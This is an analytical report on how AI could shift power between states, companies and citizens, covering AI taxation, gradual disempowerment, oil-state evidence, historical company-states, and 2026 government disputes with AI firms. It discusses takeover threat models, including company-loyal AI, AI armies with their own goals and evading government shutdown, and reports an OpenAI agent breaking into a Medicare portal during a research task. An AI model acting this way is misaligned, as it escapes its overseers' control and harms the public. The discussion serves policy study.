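Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Suppose firms in one of these countries replace workers who together earned $10 billion a year with AI services from a foreign company, and the workers find no other jobs. With a 30 percent tax on wages, the government loses $3 billion a year. How much of this it can recover depends on the foreign company's prices. The table assumes that the local firms keep the savings as profit and pay 15 percent tax on them, and that the AI company bears a 10 percent tax on its sales.

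| Price of the AI services | Tax on local firms' extra profit | Tax on AI sales | Wage tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.35 billion | $0.1 billion | $3 billion |
| $9 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.9 billion | $3 billion |

If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain stays in the country, where the state can tax it through ordinary taxes on local firms and their owners. If one or two companies can charge nearly as much for AI as the workers it replaces cost, the gain goes abroad, and a tax on AI sales becomes the main way to recover any of it. The price of AI may therefore matter more to a small state's finances than where the developer has its headquarters.

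Irwin and colleagues favor token taxes partly because the customer's government collects them, even if the model runs abroad. Governments outside the United States already make foreign sellers of digital services add tax at the checkout. The obstacle is political, since the United States threatened tariffs when European countries introduced special taxes on the sales of large digital companies, most of them American. Irwin and colleagues hope that a coalition such as the European Union could resist this pressure. A small country acting alone would have to weigh the revenue against the risk to its exports and its access to the models.

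The United States and China can tax their own AI companies, unless the companies block the tax. Faivre and Cen warn that such companies have the money and expertise to shape a tax in their favor, while the workers and consumers who would benefit are scattered.

A government can also own part of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public fund. Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because they work as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the shares become valuable as revenue from wage taxes falls. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but the government can still tax wages. A country with no AI companies could get the same protection by buying shares on foreign stock markets, as long as it bought before prices rose and the companies' home governments respected its ownership.

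### A state that can neglect its people

If governments succeed in taxing machines, they may need their people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served people's interests partly because they relied on those people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It suggests that this need for cooperation, though less visible than elections, may influence governments even more, since a government that ruined or enraged its people would lose its income and perhaps its army.

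AI could end states' need for taxpayers without anyone planning it. Competition pushes companies to replace workers and governments to automate their offices and armies. Tax revenue, public order and public services might all improve for a time. Voters would still choose politicians, but those politicians would rely on AI systems to write and interpret the laws. In the worst case, even rulers would lose control, and the state would act to preserve itself without regard for human needs. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

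Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upward. They argue that once AI owners and the governments that tax them no longer profit from other people's skills, both lose a reason to pay for schools, hospitals and roads. Drago and Laine mostly fear that a small group will keep control, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that everyone may lose it.

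In the economist Mancur Olson's model of the stationary bandit, a ruler who lives off his people's output has a reason not to ruin them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this to an AI that is far stronger than humanity and cares nothing for people. In that model, a patient AI leaves people enough to keep producing.

The argument depends on people producing something the ruler wants. Suppose a tax at rate t shrinks people's output from 100 to 100·(1 − t). The ruler then collects the most, 25, at a rate of 50 percent. If he ruined the people, he would lose all his income if they were its only source, but only about 2 percent if machines brought him another 1,000. Thompson also shows that people fare better when they can flee to a rival ruler, but rivals have little reason to compete for people who produce almost nothing.

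### What oil states show

Both predictions rely on the example of rentier states, where the evidence is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, spend freely on supporters and pay for larger security forces.

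Countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country mainly with its own past, using data that in some cases went back to 1800. They reported in 2011 that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. Many of the autocracies with oil were autocracies before they found it.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then many governments nationalized their oil industries, and the money went to the rulers. If this explanation is right, AI wealth won't make a state independent of its people unless the state gets that wealth. Untaxed AI companies would leave the government short of money and might become powerful themselves.

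In a randomized trial that Jonathan Weigel published in 2020, the government of Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent property tax collectors to some neighborhoods but not others. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. That supports the idea that people who pay taxes demand a say, although these are much smaller steps than changing who rules. In a 2004 study of many countries, Ross found that higher taxes led to democracy only when they rose relative to what the government provided. People may accept having little say if they think they get enough in return for their taxes.

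Gulf monarchies have offered such a bargain. Saudi citizens receive free health care, and many have government jobs, so Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still pay them because it fears revolt, but automated police and soldiers could weaken that fear.

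The Gulf also shows that being needed isn't enough to give people power. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet they have almost no political rights, because the government can deport and replace them. By contrast, most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work or fight, but they vote, and public pensions are among the largest items in government budgets. This suggests that the vote can protect people who contribute little to the economy. It doesn't show that the vote would survive if nearly everyone were in that position, since pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

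Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had an elected parliament from 1814 and votes for all adults by 1913, more than half a century before companies found its large oil fields. The government taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts the money in a fund that invests abroad. It aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which has recently covered between a fifth and a quarter of the budget. Taxes, mostly from outside the oil industry, pay for most of the rest. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but it doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its taxpayers. Of the two countries that would get AI wealth first, the United States and China, only the United States is an established democracy, as Norway was.

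### Who owns the income?

Revenue from AI could solve a state's money problem, but it would also strengthen the central government and make it less answerable to its people. Early modern rulers, by contrast, sometimes had to grant assemblies and rights to get money for war.

The choice of tax would make little difference to this if most people lived on government payments. Suppose the state pays each person 100 and takes back 20 through a sales tax. Everyone pays tax, but nobody could pressure the government by refusing, because it could pay out less. If people owned shares in AI companies, they would have income that didn't come from the government, which would have to tax them to get any of it. Korinek and Lockwood mention a proposal of this kind, Universal Basic Capital, but they recommend it as a way to spread wealth, not as a check on the state.

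Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, once oil money was coming in, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Privately owned shares would be harder for a government to take away, but only while courts could still stop it.

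## Could AI companies take over what states do?

A government can tax or regulate an AI company only while it can make the company obey. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a single company might become able to defy a government.

### From dependence to dominance

Her argument starts with defense. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars because criminals drive them. Software companies already use it to fix flaws before attackers find them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down a specific person. Once some armies rely on AI, their rivals have to rely on it too, and eventually no country can defend itself without it.

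This dependence gives a company little power while several others sell something similar. Cotra points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If a defense system is worth $10 billion a year to a government and a rival company's is worth $9 billion, the better supplier can demand at most $1 billion a year more than its rival, in money or other concessions. But if only the better system can stop the newest attacks, the rival's may be worth almost nothing, and the better supplier can demand nearly $10 billion.

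Cotra expects the gap in ability to widen if AI takes over AI research. She thinks that if one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers, there is a good chance it would soon have a system vastly stronger than any competitor's. A government that needed protection from that company would then have to buy it from the company itself.

The company could then follow two of the routes to power that Forethought describes. It might sell the government AI secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, or keep the AI and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. Cotra also considers a case in which no human is in control, because the AI systems running rival armies have their own goals and cooperate against both governments.

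### Speed, secrecy and hardware

The argument needs the company to move faster than its rivals can copy it and faster than its government can react. Better designs are not enough, since weapons also take factories, materials and testing. The company succeeds only if

time to build a decisive advantage < time for the government to notice + time for it to act

A government can take a long time to notice what an AI company's systems have done. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine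 days later, 92 days after the break-in. That delay is about as long as the lead Cotra has in mind.

A takeover by an AI company would be easier to notice than one break-in among billions of runs, because it would involve a great deal of computing and many employees, any of whom might talk. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. Still, inspectors who see a model once may not know what the company does with it afterward.

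Hardware is the company's weakest point. Its data centers stand on land that some government controls, so officials could cut the power. To prevent that, the company would have to run its AI somewhere out of reach or make officials afraid to act. Officials could be afraid to act if their government depended on the company's AI, because shutting down the data centers might also shut down the government's own defenses.

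Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Someone outside the company would have to verify both. The first rule would prevent exclusive access, but it could also put dangerous abilities on the market before anyone had prepared for them. She is wary of deliberately keeping several companies equally advanced, since a close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe.

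### Armies on credit

European rulers once depended on private suppliers for their armies. In 1625, the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II was at war and short of money. Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, offered to raise an army on credit. The banker Hans de Witte advanced much of the money, and the army raised more from the districts it occupied. At its peak it had more than 100,000 men.

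Rulers accepted such arrangements because they often had no other way to raise an army. Martoccio argues that until the mid-seventeenth century, mercenary companies and military entrepreneurs used force more efficiently than governments did. When rulers tried to centralize, they slowed the distribution of arms and made it harder for their commanders to make decisions. Even the Swedish army, often cited as an early national army, had only 3,000 Swedes among its 85,000 men in 1633.

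Ferdinand repaid Wallenstein partly by making him Duke of Mecklenburg. The German princes forced the emperor to dismiss Wallenstein in 1630, but Ferdinand had to recall him after Sweden won a major victory the next year. Wallenstein then negotiated with the enemy on his own behalf, and in January 1634 his colonels signed a pledge to stand by him. Ferdinand secretly declared him a traitor. Within weeks most of the army had abandoned Wallenstein, and a group of his own officers killed him.

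Emperor Ferdinand II defeated Wallenstein by offering his soldiers pardons, legal titles and Wallenstein's estates if they changed sides. He had no second army that could easily have beaten Wallenstein's. An AI company's employees could change sides too, but AI systems trained to be loyal to its chief executive might not. If they didn't, a government couldn't stop the company the way Ferdinand stopped Wallenstein.

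France had a similar problem with Bernard of Saxe-Weimar, a German prince it hired in 1635 to maintain an army of 18,000 men. Three years later he captured Breisach, a fortress on the Rhine, and wanted to keep it for himself. He died in 1639 before the dispute was settled, and France took over his army by making a deal with its senior officers.

Governments replaced these contractors gradually. After about 1650, rulers took over more of the supply and command of their standing armies, but traces of the old system lasted much longer. British army officers could buy their commissions until 1871.

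### Companies that governed

Outside Europe, private companies did more than supply soldiers. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call the largest of them company-states. These businesses had shareholders and a royal or government charter that often let them wage war, sign treaties, run courts and collect taxes.

Rulers tolerated company-states because they wanted trade and influence overseas but couldn't afford to pursue them directly. Investors supplied the money and bore most of the risk. Distance also made direct rule difficult, since a reply to a letter sent from London to India could take a year or more to arrive.

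| Company | What it governed | How its rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| English East India Company, 1600 | Much of India | Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown in 1858 |
| Dutch East India Company, 1602 | Java and trading posts across Asia | The Dutch state took it over in the 1790s, when it was deep in debt |
| Hudson's Bay Company, 1670 | Much of what is now Canada | It gave up its territory for £300,000, and Canada took over in 1870 |
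| British South Africa Company, 1889 | Present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia | Britain ended its rule in 1923 and 1924 |

The English company began as a trader, but in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army. Taxes from Bengal helped pay for further conquests, much as taxation and war reinforced each other in Tilly's account of Europe.

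Parliament was slow to control the East India Company. Many members owned its shares, and from 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. It then ran short of money, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to supervise its government in India. A 1784 law put its political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended most of its Indian trade monopoly in 1813 and all its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over only in 1858, after much of the company's Bengal army had rebelled the year before.

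Phillips and Sharman attribute the decline of company-states partly to the rising cost of fighting European rivals. They also argue that people came to see war and government as public business that no company should run for profit.

Britain could take its time regulating the East India Company because the company never seriously threatened Britain itself. Its charter, its shareholders and the navy that protected its ships were all British. The Indian kingdom of Awadh was in a far weaker position. It paid the company to station troops there, and in 1801 the company, which Parliament was already regulating, made Awadh's ruler hand over about half his territory to cover the cost. The company annexed the rest in 1856.

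### Washington and its AI companies

No AI company yet taxes a population, runs public courts or commands an army. But the American government buys important services from a few such companies, and in 2026 it had several disputes with them over who sets the terms.

The most public dispute was between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in 2025. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while the company wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

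The courts disagreed about the designations. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

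The government punished Anthropic, which says it lost billions of dollars in business, but did not get Claude without the limits. The department could drop the company partly because rivals sold similar models. If Claude had been far ahead of them, the military would have lost much more by refusing it, and the government would have had a stronger reason to accept the company's terms or seize the model.

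The US government also acted against Anthropic over a model already released to the public. On June 12, it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence was verbal and concerned a narrow way around the model's safeguards, but it complied and disabled both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

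This is strong evidence that the American government could still command a leading AI company in 2026. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly, which gives it considerable control over what reaches the market. Both are weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario, because stopping sales wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using a model itself.

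The balance is less clear in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to Barrett (2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

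So it is unclear whether anyone gave an order, let alone whether anyone disobeyed it. But the dispute shows that expertise has moved toward private companies. In the early 1970s, British government codebreakers invented public-key cryptography before academics did, and kept it secret until 1997. In 2026, private companies were telling governments about weaknesses in codes. The NSA may already have known about these weaknesses and would have had good reason not to say so. If it didn't know, it was relying on the companies' willingness to report what they found.

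### Governments without a leading AI company

The June order also showed how exposed other countries are. Any foreign bank or ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it because of a dispute between an American company and the American government.

Ukraine had a similar experience with satellites in October 2026. Its drones depend on SpaceX's Starlink network and on Starshield, a military version that SpaceX licenses to the US government. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes drones stopping in midflight and falling when Starshield slowed down. The connection failed overnight on fast-moving equipment, then returned only for speeds up to 160 kilometers an hour, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Russia's propeller-driven Geran drones fly at roughly that speed, and an interceptor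 has to fly faster to catch them.

Accounts of who was responsible conflict. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two American officials and a Western one who said the order came from inside the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who said Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, made the decision. The White House called the disruption a technical malfunction. Whichever account is true, Ukraine's pilots lost their connection, and their government could not overrule Musk or the White House.

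A supplier can limit a satellite connection, or an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, at any moment, whereas a tank keeps running for a while if its maker stops cooperating. Replacing the supplier can take years. In *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, Averre (2026) explains that the main European alternative to SpaceX's service, OneWeb, has more than 600 satellites but sells heavy terminals that cost as much as $10,000. The European Union doesn't expect to launch the first satellites of its own new network until 2029, and Ukraine's first satellite for an independent network went into orbit on a SpaceX rocket.

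Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows what a rich country without a leading AI company can do. The government plans an AI regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. Officials have also suggested making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has leverage because companies want to sell to Australians and build data centers there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach has led to closer scrutiny of data center approvals.

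But Australian police can't search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not opened patient records. Australia would need the company's cooperation, or Washington's, to check what happened on OpenAI's side.

### What each side can withhold

| Source of power | Who has it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Law and licensing | Mainly the host government; others can regulate local sales | Courts can block an order, and a company can leave a small market |
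| Police | The government where the staff and computers are | Seized computers are of little use without people who can run them |
| Land and electricity | Any government with data centers on its territory | Its own services may run on them |
| Chip supply | The United States and the few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines | Companies can keep using the chips they have |
| Expertise | AI companies | Employees can leave or work for the government |
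| Exclusive models | The company that built them | Rivals have so far caught up within months |
| Withholding service | The company, or its host government by order | Customers can switch if there is a good substitute |

The government that hosts a leading AI company can use all the powers in the first four rows, and it could also nationalize the company. The United States took over its railroads in December 1917, during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in 1920. But courts can prevent such a seizure. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

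A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks the state is much more likely to partly or fully nationalize AI companies than to be overpowered by one. The executive branch would then have great influence over what the most advanced AI is trained to do. Nationalization would protect the government from the company, but it could also give a president exclusive access to powerful AI, which Forethought warns could make a coup possible.

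Nationalizing American AI companies would do little for other countries. They would be buying from the American government instead of a company, and it could still cut them off. Awadh, which the East India Company annexed in 1856, remained under British rule when the Crown replaced the Company two years later.

A smaller state can reduce the risk by buying from companies in more than one country and keeping an open-weight model on chips it owns. Nobody abroad could switch that model off. It would be some months behind the best models, so a foreign supplier could demand only as much as the advantage of a newer model was worth to the state. That could be almost anything if the state were under attack by someone with the newest model.
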